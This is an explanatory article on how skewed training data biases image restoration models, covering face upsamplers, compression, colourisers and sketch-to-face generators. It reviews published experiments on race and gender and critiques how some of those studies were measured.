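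PULSE turned 81 per cent of the cats into dogs when cats were rare in the training data, and 98 per cent of the dogs into cats when dogs were rare. With the balanced generator, it made roughly as many errors on cats as on dogs. LeCun's prediction about Senegal therefore looks broadly right, at least in these tests on animals.

The comparison across each row supports his critics. With the 20 per cent cat generator, cats made up 20 per cent of the input photographs but only 5 per cent of PULSE's outputs, against 18 per cent for posterior sampling. Both methods used the same data, so PULSE's search caused the amplification. Posterior sampling still got 56 per cent of the cats wrong, compared with 12 per cent of the dogs.

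The 1 × 1 inputs test the theory directly, because a single pixel reveals almost nothing about the species. A perfect sampler with a prior of 20 per cent cats should turn four fifths of the 125 cats into dogs and one fifth of the 500 dogs into cats, making 100 errors of each kind. Jalal and colleagues' sampler made 102 and 106 errors.

PULSE matches the theory less closely. A program that always chose the more probable species would have made no errors on dogs in that test, but PULSE made 58. With the balanced generator and 8 × 8 inputs, PULSE made 339 errors and the sampler made 265, although choosing the more probable species should produce fewer errors than sampling. PULSE favours the majority much as a program that chose the more probable species would, but it also seems to search rather poorly.

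### Sampling with noisy steps

Nobody can list every possible picture and draw one in proportion to its probability. Jalal and colleagues approximated the draw with Langevin dynamics, a method that improves a picture in small steps and adds random noise at each one:

new *x* = *x* + γ × slope of log p(*x* | *y*) + √(2γ) × noise

Here *x* is the current picture, *y* the blurred input and γ the step size. The slope term makes the picture more probable, meaning a better match to the input and a more typical animal. Without the noise, the picture would settle at the nearest peak of probability, but the noise keeps moving it away. If the steps are small and the run is long, the picture spends time near each kind of picture in proportion to that kind's posterior probability, so stopping the run gives roughly a random draw from the posterior.

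A short run can get stuck, because there are few plausible pictures halfway between a cat and a dog. Jalal and colleagues therefore treated the input as unreliable at first, so the picture could change a lot, and made the picture match the input more closely over 1,500 steps. With StyleGAN2, the steps changed the numbers fed into the generator instead of the pixels.

They also restored human faces, but PULSE and the sampler used different generators in that experiment, and the counts covered glasses and age, not race. For race, they gave only example pictures, in which the sampler preserved people's features better than PULSE did.

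### Five upsamplers and two training sets

Laszkiewicz and colleagues measured race directly. They trained five upsamplers on the roughly 87,000 training photographs in FairFace, and again on UnfairFace, a subset of about 20,000 chosen to imitate the racial mix of CelebA. More than 80 per cent of UnfairFace is labelled White, and only 0.05 per cent, about ten photographs, is labelled Southeast Asian.

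The five methods were PULSE, Pixel2Style2Pixel (pSp), a version of pSp adapted for fairness, Jalal and colleagues' posterior sampling, and DDRM. pSp trains a network to convert the input directly into StyleGAN's internal numbers. DDRM is a fast method that uses a diffusion model and aims to sample from the posterior in about 20 steps. Each method enlarged 1,400 test faces, 200 from each category, from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128 pixels. The table shows how often a classifier found that the perceived race of the output differed from that of the original.

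| Method | Trained on UnfairFace | Trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | 56% | 37% |
| Fairness-adapted pSp | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

All the models trained on UnfairFace had fairly low error rates for White faces and high error rates for other groups. Errors were highest for Southeast Asian and Indian faces, the two rarest groups in that training set. In the examples, models trained on UnfairFace also failed to reproduce bindis and headscarves, which error rates don't capture, and headscarves remained blurry even after training on FairFace.

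The effect of the training data evidently depends on the method. Changing the training set nearly halved DDRM's errors but reduced PULSE's only a little. PULSE still got the race wrong more than half the time after balanced training, so LeCun's remedy would have done little for the program he was discussing, at least on this measure.

The adapted pSp draws its training examples evenly from the groups, much as he proposed. It also adds a penalty for errors that a race classifier detects and a term that shapes how the network represents different groups. These changes cut the error rate on UnfairFace by ten percentage points without any new photographs. The adapted pSp still made more errors than ordinary pSp trained on FairFace, which is unsurprising because one group has only ten photographs, repeated throughout training.

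The result for posterior sampling is the hardest to explain. The difference between 33 and 31 per cent could be due to chance, yet in theory a sampler with a skewed prior should do worse on a balanced set of people. One possible reason is that a 16 × 16 colour picture contains enough information to settle most cases, so the prior has little effect. But DDRM, which also aims at posterior sampling, received the same inputs, and its errors doubled with the skewed data. As with the restoration method that Xu and colleagues examined, a developer can't assume that a program described as a sampler behaves like one.

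### Inputs with almost no information

Laszkiewicz and colleagues also tested the models on inputs with very little information. They averaged all the test faces in each category into one picture and shrank it to 4 × 4 pixels. They then ran each method 100 times on each of the seven pictures to enlarge it, so an unbiased method would give every category about a seventh of the 700 outputs. They left out the two versions of pSp because they always return the same face for the same input.

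After training on UnfairFace, PULSE produced White faces in about 97 per cent of its outputs, DDRM in about 94 per cent and posterior sampling in about 71 per cent. These percentages are calculated from the published score, which is the largest gap between any category's share and one seventh. The training mix had hardly affected posterior sampling with 16 × 16 inputs, but it had a strong effect here, as the theory predicts.

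With balanced training data, DDRM and posterior sampling came much closer to producing equal shares of the seven categories. Each share was within about 11 percentage points of one seventh, although Black faces remained clearly under-represented. PULSE no longer produced any White faces. Nearly all its outputs were Southeast Asian or Latino, and one category made up about 63 per cent. The data had no majority to amplify, so the skew must come from something else, such as how the search moves through StyleGAN's space or which kinds of face match a blurry average.

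The inputs may contain more information about race than the test assumes. An average of 200 Black faces is probably darker than an average of 200 White ones, even at 4 × 4 pixels, and a good model should use that clue. An averaged face is also smoother than any photograph in the training set, and models can behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs. Both problems make the exact shares hard to interpret, but neither could easily produce a swing from 97 per cent White to none.

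### Other explanations for the gap

FairFace is more than four times the size of UnfairFace, so some of the improvement could come from having more photographs, but size is probably not the main cause. The StyleGAN2 generator used by PULSE and pSp had almost the same quality score on both sets, with an FID of 5.61 for FairFace and 5.89 for UnfairFace. The models trained on UnfairFace also did well on White faces, so they had not simply failed to learn from a smaller set.

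The effect of a group's share of the dataset is harder to separate from the effect of its number of photographs. Southeast Asian people make up a tiny share of UnfairFace, but their ten photographs would be too few even if they were half the dataset. Laszkiewicz and colleagues did not train on a balanced set of 20,000 photographs, which would help separate the two effects because each group would still have nearly 3,000.

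The race classifier is another source of error, since it agrees with FairFace's labels only about 71 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used only test photographs that it had labelled correctly, but it could still mislabel a good reconstruction whose features differed slightly from the original's. Its mistakes probably account for part of the 30 to 37 per cent error rates after balanced training. They are less likely to explain DDRM's improvement from 68 to 36 per cent, because the same classifier judged both sets of outputs, which were equally blurry.

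No method passed the fairness tests, even after balanced training. The tests checked whether success rates were equal for all seven groups and whether each group received a seventh of the outputs. Tests of exact equality detect smaller gaps as the sample grows, and 1,400 faces are enough to detect modest ones, so the size of the gap is more informative than the failure itself. DDRM failed with both UnfairFace and FairFace, but its failure with FairFace was much less serious. With UnfairFace, the most common category made up about 55 per cent of its outputs, while with FairFace no category was more than about six percentage points from the 14 per cent target.

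Counting categories can also hide differences in how poorly a model performs for each group. Ohayon and colleagues tested face upsamplers on groups defined by age and ethnicity. The parity measure rated older Asian and older non-Asian people equally, because almost none of the outputs for either group counted as correct. The Group Perceptual Index, which compares whole sets of pictures, showed better results for the older non-Asian group.

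### Turning a profile to the front

In *Exploring Biases and Prejudice of Facial Synthesis via Semantic Latent Space*, Shen, Plested and colleagues (2021) studied networks that generate the front view of a face from a side photograph, which leaves out half the face. They used pix2pix and a related network, Pairwise-GAN. They varied the gender mix of the training data, rather than the racial mix, in six steps. Commercial software then labelled the gender of the outputs for 47 men and 47 women.

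With all-male training data, only 8.9 per cent of the women appeared as women in the output images. The researchers then removed some of Pairwise-GAN's internal connections because they suspected that these passed on the bias. The table gives the results for the modified network.

| Men in training set | Women in training set | Men shown as men | Women shown as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 880 | 96% | 74% |
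| 1,320 | 880 | 90% | 84% |
| 1,454 | 624 | 94% | 79% |
| 1,454 | 364 | 96% | 63% |
| 1,454 | 162 | 99% | 30% |
| 1,454 | 0 | 100% | 2% |

The decline is steep when women make up less than 30 per cent of the training data, and the order of the last four rows leaves little doubt that the training data caused it. The modification did not help much with gender, but it fixed a separate fault in which about 4 per cent of the women's photographs had produced no recognisable face after all-male training.

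Shen and colleagues conclude that an even split is not the best mix, since women did better with 40 per cent. But the difference between 74 and 84 per cent is only about five women, which could easily be chance. The number of women is the same in these two rows and only their share changes, yet there is no sign that the smaller share did any harm. In the later rows the number and the share fall together, as in UnfairFace, so the experiment can't show which of them matters more there.

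Results were also worse for women than for men when the training data contained equal numbers of each. Shen and colleagues attribute this mostly to the labelling software, since such software often mistakes women for men.

The unmodified networks also received plain grey rectangles, which contain no information about a person. Three networks for each training mix were tested on nine shades of grey, giving 27 results per mix. With 90 per cent men in training, all 27 results were male. With an even split, 21 were female, 5 male and one mixed. A network that returns one answer per input can thus produce only men after training on a nine-to-one male majority, and its results can be skewed even when the training data is balanced, as PULSE's were. The 27 results are not independent, though, because a network often produced nearly the same person from several shades.

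### Faces in compressed files

*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) found similar changes in image compression, where software reduces a photograph to a small file and a network rebuilds it. The paper tested nine neural compression models on photographs of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian people. As the files became smaller, the rebuilt African faces became lighter, while faces from the other groups changed less.

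Training data can affect both which details a compression model keeps in the file and how it fills in the missing ones. In the upsampling experiments, the researchers chose the blur, so the training data could affect only the second of these. If dark skin is rare in the training data, using few bits to record it adds little to a compression model's total training error.

Standard measures of how far a rebuilt picture departs from the original barely reflected the problem. For one model trained on CelebA, two common measures were nearly identical across the four groups. Qiu and colleagues detected the lightening only when they used classifiers to check particular features such as skin type, eye shape and hair. The diffusion-based models had a severe skin-type bias against African faces, but the GAN-based model did not. Racially balanced training reduced the bias in only some cases.

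Human annotators confirmed that the models had altered people's features. But the classifiers also contributed to the measured bias, because blur raised their error rates more for some skin colours than for others. The same weakness could affect the race counts for upsamplers, particularly when one method's outputs are blurrier than another's.

Training on degraded pictures does not necessarily reduce racial bias either. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) is about software that identifies people rather than redrawing them. Training networks on low-resolution faces made them more accurate overall but did not consistently narrow the gap between racial groups. The networks remained most accurate for Caucasian faces and least accurate for African ones.

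## Colourising black-and-white photographs

Most colourisers keep the brightness of every pixel and add only colour, so a skewed training set can change the hue and saturation of a person's skin, but hardly its lightness. They can alter a face much less than an upsampler, which can produce a new nose or hairline because a blurred input doesn't determine the shape of the face. Newer colourisers that redraw the whole picture can also change the skin's lightness.

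### Keeping the lightness

In the standard method, a network predicts the CIELAB colour channels a and b from the lightness channel L. The software then combines them with the original L and converts the result to red, green and blue values. Maheshwari, Ali and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Luminance*, call such a model "mathematically incapable of altering brightness".

DeOldify produces the same result in a different way. In *DeOldify*, a review of the code, Salmona, Bouza and Delon (2022) explain that the program's network produces a complete colour picture. A final step then replaces that picture's brightness with the brightness of the grey photo.

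A calculation with two invented skin colours shows how much this limits the damage. One is a brown with red, green and blue values of 120, 80 and 60, and the other is a pale beige with values of 230, 190 and 170.

| Skin | L | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 38 | 14 | 19 |
| Beige | 80 | 11 | 15 |
| Brown, with the colour channels of beige | 38 | 11 | 15 |
| Brown, left grey | 38 | 0 | 0 |

The two skins are 42 units apart in lightness but only about 4 units apart in colour. If a colouriser mistakes the brown-skinned person for a beige-skinned one, the face comes out a slightly duller brown. Leaving the face grey is a much larger error, about 23 units. Thong and colleagues point out, however, that some ethnic groups have similar skin lightness but different hues, so a wrong guess could make yellowish skin visibly pink.

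In the earlier 90/10 example, sampling gave lighter skin to 80 of the 100 darker-skinned people. A colouriser that keeps the photograph's lightness channel can't make that error, whatever its training mix. The mix can still affect the hue of their skin and how grey it looks.

### Why the colours come out dull

Squared error pulls uncertain colours towards a greyish average, and the mix of colours in the training photographs adds to the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that dull pixels outnumber vivid ones by orders of magnitude in their training set, because so many pixels show clouds, pavement, dirt and walls. A network can therefore keep its average penalty low by predicting the dull pixels accurately.

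The extra weight that they give to rare colours multiplies the penalty for each pixel:

weight ∝ 1 / ((1 − λ)*p* + λ/313)

Here *p* is the smoothed share of training pixels with that colour, 313 is the number of colours the network can choose from, and λ is set to one half. A colour that almost never occurs gets about 32 times the weight of one that fills a tenth of all pixels. But the 313 colours are combinations of a and b, in steps of 10 units, and don't include lightness. The brown and the beige in the table would therefore get about the same weight, even if brown-skinned people were very rare in the dataset.

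Zhang and colleagues tested the weighting by showing people an original photograph and a recoloured version for one second each. People took the recoloured version for the real one 32 per cent of the time with the weighting, 25 per cent without it, and 21 per cent when the network was trained to minimise squared error. In some pairs, most viewers chose the recoloured version as the real one, often because the original had unusual colours or poor white balance and the network's colours were more typical. A colouriser can therefore score better on a realism test by replacing a person's unusual but real skin colour with a common one.

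Pixel accuracy is no better a guide. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the full system scored 89.5, a program that left every picture grey scored 89.1, and the network without the weighting scored 91.6. When Zhang and colleagues counted rare colours as heavily as common ones, the full system scored 67.3 and the grey pictures 58.0.

*Automatic Image Colorization with Convolutional Neural Networks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) uses the same 313 colours but drops the weighting because it disrupted training.

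### DeOldify's colour shifts

DeOldify comes in three versions, which differ mainly in how much adversarial training they received. According to Goree's *The Limits of AI Image Colorization* (2021), the technical companion to the Hyperallergic article, the "artistic" version received five rounds, "stable" three and "video" one. More rounds produce bolder colours and more obvious mistakes. Because all three versions were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of modern web photographs, much of the difference between them in how dull a face looks comes from the training procedure.

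The most systematic measurements come from Stapel, Weers and Bucur (2022), in *Bias in Automated Image Colorization*. They took 25,559 colour photographs from ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes that DeOldify had not been trained on, converted them to grey and recoloured them. They then compared the overall distribution of colours before and after. To find where in each picture the colours changed, they also reduced each photograph to a 64-by-64 grid and compared the cells.

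Recolouring heavily desaturated the pictures almost everywhere. Strong reds and greens became much rarer, while lightness changed little. Most of the picture also shifted towards blue, especially in the centre, although patches of sky lost some blue.

Stapel and colleagues also tested whether DeOldify pulls pictures towards the average colour of its training photographs, a brownish grey that they call "mud". The distance to mud shrank on average, and more for the stable version than for the artistic one. This is weaker evidence that the training data influenced the output than it seems, because mud is close to grey, and any colouriser that dulls its pictures will move them towards it, even if its training data were perfectly balanced. The average colour also covers everything in ImageNet's photographs, not just people.

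The researchers sorted up to 400 pictures with especially large colour shifts by hand, according to the type of error. Five per cent had stayed essentially grey, and in 23 per cent one dominant object had not been coloured. They judged 60 per cent plausible despite the shifts, so a viewer without the original would probably not notice most of these errors.

Stapel and colleagues did not measure skin or faces separately. Skin colours lie on the red and yellow side of CIELAB, so a loss of red combined with a shift towards blue would make a face greyer. It is unknown whether this happened to people in the photographs, and whether it affected dark and light skin equally. ADE20K labels the objects in each scene and some of their parts, so researchers could repeat the measurements on people alone.

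Goree reports that when DeOldify colourised the 1943 photograph of the woman with the drill, it lightened her skin and turned her red bandana yellow and her navy dress grey. The changes to the bandana and dress fit the measurements. The lighter skin is harder to explain, because the program restores the brightness of the grey photo. Even if it had left the brown skin in the table completely grey, the L value would have changed by less than one unit.

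One possible explanation is the conversion to grey, which Goree did in an image editor. A formula that gives extra weight to red would have lightened brown skin before DeOldify received the picture. Weaker colour might also have made the skin seem lighter. Comparing the brightness of the original, the grey version and the output would show the cause.

### Comparing seven racial groups

*Colorful Bias*, a 2024 student project by Du, tested colourisers on faces from different groups. Du divided the FairFace dataset into 126 subgroups by age, gender and race and drew 22 photographs from each, 2,772 in all. Du then recoloured grey versions of the photographs with five methods: a colour-transfer technique from 2001, two networks by Zhang and colleagues from 2016 and 2017, DeOldify, and DDColor, a network from 2023.

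One of Du's measures was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is computed from the squared difference between the pixels of the output and the original. It is measured in decibels (dB), and higher values are better. The table gives the averages over all five methods.

| Group | Mean PSNR (dB) | Standard deviation (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian | 23.4 | 4.8 |
| Black | 23.5 | 4.6 |
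| East Asian | 23.6 | 4.2 |
| Indian | 23.7 | 4.5 |
| White | 23.8 | 4.1 |
| Latino | 23.9 | 4.4 |
| Middle Eastern | 24.3 | 5.0 |

The gap between Black and White faces is 0.3 dB, which means the typical pixel error is about 3 per cent larger for Black faces. Scores within each group vary by more than ten times as much. With 396 photographs per group, a gap this size could be due to chance.

In Du's statistical model, quality differs more between colourisation methods (by up to 2.2 dB) than between races (by up to 1.4 dB). Du nevertheless concludes that race appears to matter more, because the race effects were two to five times as large as the method effects. This misreads the model, which predicts a photograph's PSNR by adding one number for the person's race and another for the method to a baseline of 21.9 dB. The numbers for the seven racial groups range from 2.7 to 4.2 dB. Since every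 person in the data belongs to one of these groups, the 2.7 dB that all of them receive is really part of the baseline, and only the differences between races matter.

Even the 1.4 dB figure applies only to the 2001 technique. The model also includes adjustments for each combination of race and method, and adding them gives the following results.

| Method | PSNR for Black faces, relative to the 2001 technique (dB) | Largest gap between races (dB) | White minus Black (dB) |
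|---|---|---|---|
| Colour transfer, 2001 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2016 | −2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2017 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| DeOldify, 2018 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| DDColor, 2023 | −2.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

For the four neural networks, the choice of method therefore matters more than race. Du also calls all the race effects on PSNR statistically significant, but the test compares each effect with zero when it should compare the races with one another.

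PSNR is a poor test of skin colour, so none of this shows that the colourisers treat skin fairly. It covers the whole picture, including clothes and background, and does not record the direction of an error, so it cannot show whether darker-skinned people came out paler, pinker or greyer. In the earlier example, the score would be 20.1 dB whether the brown skin was left grey or made too vivid by the same amount. The other measures that Du put into the statistical model, NIQE and MUSIQ, rate how good a picture looks without comparing it with the original. Standard scores also failed to reveal changes in skin in Qiu and colleagues' work on compressed faces.

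*Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (2026), a study of photo retouching, gives an example of a better test. It measures errors on skin separately and records their direction as well as their size. In 70 portraits, a small retouching network shifted skin by an average of 7.0 units towards green, while the rest of the picture shifted by only 0.8. A correction almost eliminated the average shift on skin, but it moved the rest of the picture 3.7 units towards magenta and raised the error in skin on the blue–yellow axis from 5.1 to 9.0. A colouriser's developer who checked only one colour channel could miss a similar side effect.

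### Models that redraw the face

GFP-GAN, a program that repairs damaged portraits, can change a face's colour and lightness. It combines features of the damaged photo with a StyleGAN2 face generator to redraw the whole face, adding colour if the input has none. Its developers trained it on FFHQ. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior*, report that it works well on most dark-skinned faces, partly because they penalised outputs that differed from the original or no longer looked like the same person. But they warn that "the face color may have a bias" when the input is grey, and say that a diverse and balanced dataset is needed.

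The warning agrees with the theory, but the only evidence is one example picture. The developers tested the program on 180 photographs of children, many of them black and white, but scored them only for general image quality.

A 2025 conference abstract, *Addressing Racial Bias in AI-Driven Photo Restoration*, comes closer to testing the remedy. It reports that existing restoration models altered African features in 72 per cent of 500 damaged photographs, in some cases lightening the skin by 15 to 25 per cent. After further training on 5,000 historical images of African people, the share fell to 18 per cent. However, the researchers also changed the loss function and added modules that preserve the shape of the face, and any of these changes could account for part of the improvement.

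No published study has compared how a colouriser colours the same faces when only the racial mix of its training data changes. The experiment would be fairly easy, because FairFace and its skewed subset UnfairFace already exist. The signed errors in a and b would show how each trained version changes skin colour. Testing both a standard colouriser and a model that redraws the picture would also show how much protection the fixed lightness gives. For now, the claim that skewed data causes colourisers to get skin wrong rests on theory and on experiments with other kinds of input.

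### Old film and image editors

Developers have a good reason to let a model change the lightness. Early orthochromatic film did not respond to red light, so red objects look too dark in many old photographs. Maheshwari and colleagues imitate this film by averaging the green and blue values and ignoring red. By that formula, the invented brown skin drops from a grey value of 90 to 70 and the beige from 200 to 180. The 20-point loss is 22 per cent of the brown skin's brightness and 10 per cent of the beige's. A standard colouriser has to preserve this darkening, so it may make people's skin too dark in some archives.

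Maheshwari and colleagues solved the problem by further training a diffusion-based image editor on 34,745 photographs in both modern and imitation orthochromatic grey. The trained editor can brighten areas that the film had darkened. Before this training, it tended to alter the content of pictures. When the researchers converted its outputs back to grey, their similarity to the inputs was about 0.36, where 1 means identical. Training raised this to between 0.81 and 0.88. The researchers did not report results for skin or for different groups of people.

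Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ColorFLUX*, also adapted a diffusion model to old photographs. In the last stage of training, they steered the model towards realistic, vivid pictures and away from versions with altered brightness, lower contrast or weaker colour. They describe the aim as matching modern taste, but colours that suit modern taste may not match how the people in the photographs looked.

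A vision-language model scored ColorFLUX and other systems on 50 real old photographs. ColorFLUX scored 83.2 out of 100 overall, DDColor 82.7 and DeOldify 80.9. Doubao, a commercial system, had the richest colours but came last overall with 75.2, with the lowest scores for plausible colours and for preserving the structure of the picture. The photographs had no colour originals, so the scores could not show whether any of the systems had given the sitters the right skin colour.

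Tests of general-purpose chatbots are even less systematic, and their findings conflict. *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (2025) praises OpenAI's GPT-4o for producing convincing colours and preserving structure. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) found that it changed the content of pictures, including the shape of one person's face. Both rely on example pictures, and OpenAI has since released newer models. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025) tested a Google model on 14 image-processing tasks. The model's results often looked better than those of specialised programs but matched the reference pictures less closely.

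In *AI Colorization Rabbit Hole*, Toback (2026) tried more than a dozen tools and settings on the same 1950s photograph of his father-in-law, usually asking them only to colourise it. ChatGPT 5.2 impressed him, while Google's Gemini gave the face an airbrushed blush. Two tools ignored the photograph and generated a new image, and another smoothed the man's face and slightly altered his features without adding much colour. The test shows that asking for colour may also produce a different face, but one portrait can't show whether such tools treat groups differently.

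### The dispute over historical photographs

Critics also objected to colourised archives for reasons other than skin colour. In 2021 Vice published portraits of Khmer Rouge victims that the colouriser Matt Loughrey had altered, in some cases by adding smiles. Fortune (2021) reports that the Cambodian government condemned the pictures and that Vice withdrew them and apologised. The columnist Heather Mallick called them "thoughtless, ahistorical and self-congratulatory", according to PetaPixel's *The Controversial History of Colorizing Black-and-White Photos* (2021). The smiles did more harm than any error in colour, and a person chose to add them, so this is a case of altered evidence rather than biased training data.

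The writer Gwen C. Katz took colour photographs that Sergey Prokudin-Gorsky had made in Russia between 1909 and 1915, removed the colour and had software put it back. In a thread that Fourmilab (2021) reproduced, she argued that the muddy results spread modern biases about the past and that colouring should be left to experts who can consult paintings and other sources. Her examples are consistent with the desaturation that Stapel and colleagues measured, though she chose them to make a point.

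Jordan Lloyd, a professional colouriser, works roughly as Katz recommends. He often spends dozens of hours on a picture, and told Scienceline (2021) that an automatically coloured version of a D-Day photograph he had also worked on "looked terrible". Research can often establish the colour of a uniform or a street sign, but it helps less with an unnamed person's skin. Fortune gives the example of Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother*, in which colourisers have to guess the colour of the woman's jacket and how her skin looked in that light.

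The art historian Sonja Drimmer rejects the idea that colour brings the past back to life. As quoted in *AI Colorized Image*, a post by a student at Carleton College, she says colourisation tools "recreate what is already a recreation", now with the approval of computer science. The student found the colourised image so convincing that it almost seemed to show the real scene. This supports Drimmer's worry, because viewers who trust the colours will also trust any errors in people's skin colour.

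Defenders reply that colour can move people and interest them in history. Goree, despite criticising DeOldify, wrote in Hyperallergic that people needn't stop using such tools, because seeing an ancestor in colour can be a powerful experience. A commentator quoted by Gizmodo was glad if a colourised picture led people to learn about early photography. These benefits depend little on whether the colours are accurate, so they do not answer the objection about evidence. They are a better reason to colourise a family's framed portrait than an unlabelled picture in an archive. Goree adds that once a picture circulates online, nobody can tell from the pixels alone whether its colours are genuine.

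### Colour hints and reference pictures

Users can reduce the influence of the training data by supplying the missing colour themselves. Salmona and colleagues describe two methods that predate modern neural networks. In one, the user scribbles a colour on part of the picture, and the software spreads it through smooth areas until it reaches an edge. A brown dab on a cheek could colour most of the face. In the other, the user supplies a colour photograph, and the software matches small patches of the grey picture to similar patches in the colour one. Newer systems also accept written descriptions.

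Goree suggests that the software should prompt the user to pick the most reasonable of several colours for a person's skin instead of selecting one automatically. This helps only if the user knows the answer. Using a reference picture adds another risk, because an archivist who colours every portrait from the same photograph gives all the sitters the complexion of the person in it.

A colouriser can apply a written hint to the wrong object. Maheshwari and colleagues asked the colouriser COCO-LC for a blue, a yellow and a cyan cup, and it made the middle one red. A similar mistake in a group portrait could give one person's skin colour to another. In benchmarks, a captioning program often writes the description used as the hint, so the hint may contain the program's guesses about the sitter rather than a person's knowledge.

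Hints also can't correct lightness, which a standard colouriser leaves unchanged. If orthochromatic film has darkened a woman's face, her granddaughter can choose the right hue, but the skin will stay too dark unless the software can also change the lightness.

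## Generating faces from edges, sketches and normal maps

A colouriser that copies the lightness of a grey photo can make only small errors in skin colour. An edge map or normal map doesn't record skin lightness, so a model that turns one into a portrait must generate the lightness as well as the hue. The hypothetical brown and beige skins in the colouriser example differed by 42 units in lightness and about 4 in colour, and a model working from an edge map or normal map can get both wrong. In theory, the training mix should therefore matter more for these models than for colourisers. But there are few direct tests, and most of the evidence concerns glasses and hats rather than skin.

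### What an outline reveals

An outline may hint at skin colour through hair, clothes and the shape of the features. Tanjim (2023), in *Debiasing Image Generative Models*, a doctoral thesis, gives some idea of what survives in one. Tanjim trained a classifier on colour photographs from CelebA-HQ and ran it on blurred photographs and on sketches. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of faces labelled with a trait that really have it) and recall (the share of faces with the trait that the classifier finds):

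F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Trait | Share of dataset | Colour photos | Blurred photos | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Hat | 3.6% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Baldness | 2.4% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Male | 36.9% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Black hair | 22.0% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blond hair | 17.1% | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

Glasses are easier to detect in a sketch than in a blurred photo, while hair colour is almost entirely lost. Skin colour should be more like hair colour than glasses, since both are colours of large areas and not shapes. The low scores are less reliable than the high ones because the classifier was trained on photographs. It scored only 0.22 on baldness, which people can usually see in a drawing, and a network trained on sketches might extract more. CelebA-HQ has no race labels, so the test doesn't show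 how well anyone could infer race from a sketch.

Edge maps may also contain a clue to skin colour that doesn't depend on hair or clothes. An edge detector draws a line where brightness changes by more than some threshold, and the same shadow changes the brightness of dark skin less than that of light skin. Suppose the light on a cheek drops by a fifth at the edge of a shadow. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, skin that reflects 60 per cent of the light darkens by 0.12, and skin that reflects 30 per cent by 0.06. With a threshold of 0.1, only the lighter cheek gets a line. A model could learn to associate sparse lines with dark skin, and it would also have less detail to work from when it drew darker-skinned people. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and cameras adjust brightness in ways that shrink the difference.

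Without a useful clue about skin tone, the model can only rely on the prior. In the 90/10 example, a dim grey face raised the chance of darker skin from 10 to 25 per cent, while a blank outline left it at 10 per cent.

### Glasses that disappear

A model can also fail to use evidence that the input does contain. Tanjim, Singh and colleagues demonstrated this in *Debiasing Image-to-Image Translation Models* (2022) with Pixel2Style2Pixel (pSp), one of the upsamplers in the benchmark by Laszkiewicz and colleagues. The pSp encoder, which converts the input into latent codes for StyleGAN2, was trained on CelebA-HQ. StyleGAN2 itself had been trained on FFHQ, and its weights stayed frozen.

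The classifier's F1 score for glasses fell from 0.98 on real photographs to 0.10 on pSp's outputs, and its score for hats fell from 0.89 to 0.25. According to the thesis, pSp generated these outputs from photographs that had been shrunk by a factor of eight and then enlarged. The paper shows this task beside the sketch task, so the figures are easy to mistake for results on sketches. The classifier still scored 0.66 for glasses and 0.85 for hats on the blurred inputs, so pSp's outputs contained less evidence of both than the images it started from. If the classifier never reported glasses on people who wore none, a score of 0.10 means that only about one in twenty glasses wearers kept their glasses.

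Tanjim and colleagues attribute these losses to the rarity of the traits. No trait found in more than 17 per cent of the photographs lost more than 0.05. But baldness, the rarest trait, fell only from 0.81 to 0.72, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. A bald head may be harder to lose than thin glasses frames because it is still a large patch of skin colour when blurred.

The sketch results come from a separate test, which used 150 faces with and 150 without each trait. The table shows a classifier's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the trait was present in portraits generated from sketches of people who had it. The last four columns show attempts to repair the model.

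| Trait | Original pSp | Resampling | Resampling and contrastive loss | Resampling and classifier | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 30 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Baldness | 47 | 85 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Hat | 16 | 32 | 50 | 79 | 80 |

People without the trait scored at least 95 with every version, so the original model's errors fell almost entirely on the minority.

A model that applied Bayes' rule correctly would rarely make these errors. With glasses on 4.9 per cent of faces, the prior odds are about 1 to 19, but an outline with clear frames must be far more than 19 times as common among people who wear glasses as among people who don't. The most probable output and nearly every sample should therefore show glasses. A model that fills in a missing skin colour from its prior can at least be right on average for people who resemble the training set, whereas erasing plainly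 visible glasses is wrong for any population.

The same fault could affect race in two ways. A model might remove a headscarf or replace braided hair with a more common style, which would misrepresent the person even if the skin colour were right. Doing so would also remove one of the outline's few clues to skin colour. The upsamplers trained on UnfairFace had similar trouble with headscarves and bindis.

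### Where pSp gets its colours

Tanjim and colleagues trace the missing glasses to the encoder. The frozen StyleGAN2 generator could draw glasses and hats, since it did so once they retrained the encoder. They think that when few training faces have a trait, the encoder gives those faces nearly the same internal numbers as other faces, so the generator has no way to distinguish them.

Skin colour may come from FFHQ rather than CelebA-HQ. The instructions for pSp, reproduced with the code of *fair psp*, an unofficial version of the repaired model, strongly recommend filling the last ten of the 18 layers with random numbers when the input is a sketch. In StyleGAN, those layers mainly control colour and fine detail. The face then gets its shape from an encoder trained on CelebA-HQ, but its skin colour largely from what the generator learned from FFHQ. Rebalancing CelebA-HQ might therefore restore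 people's glasses but do little to correct their skin colour.

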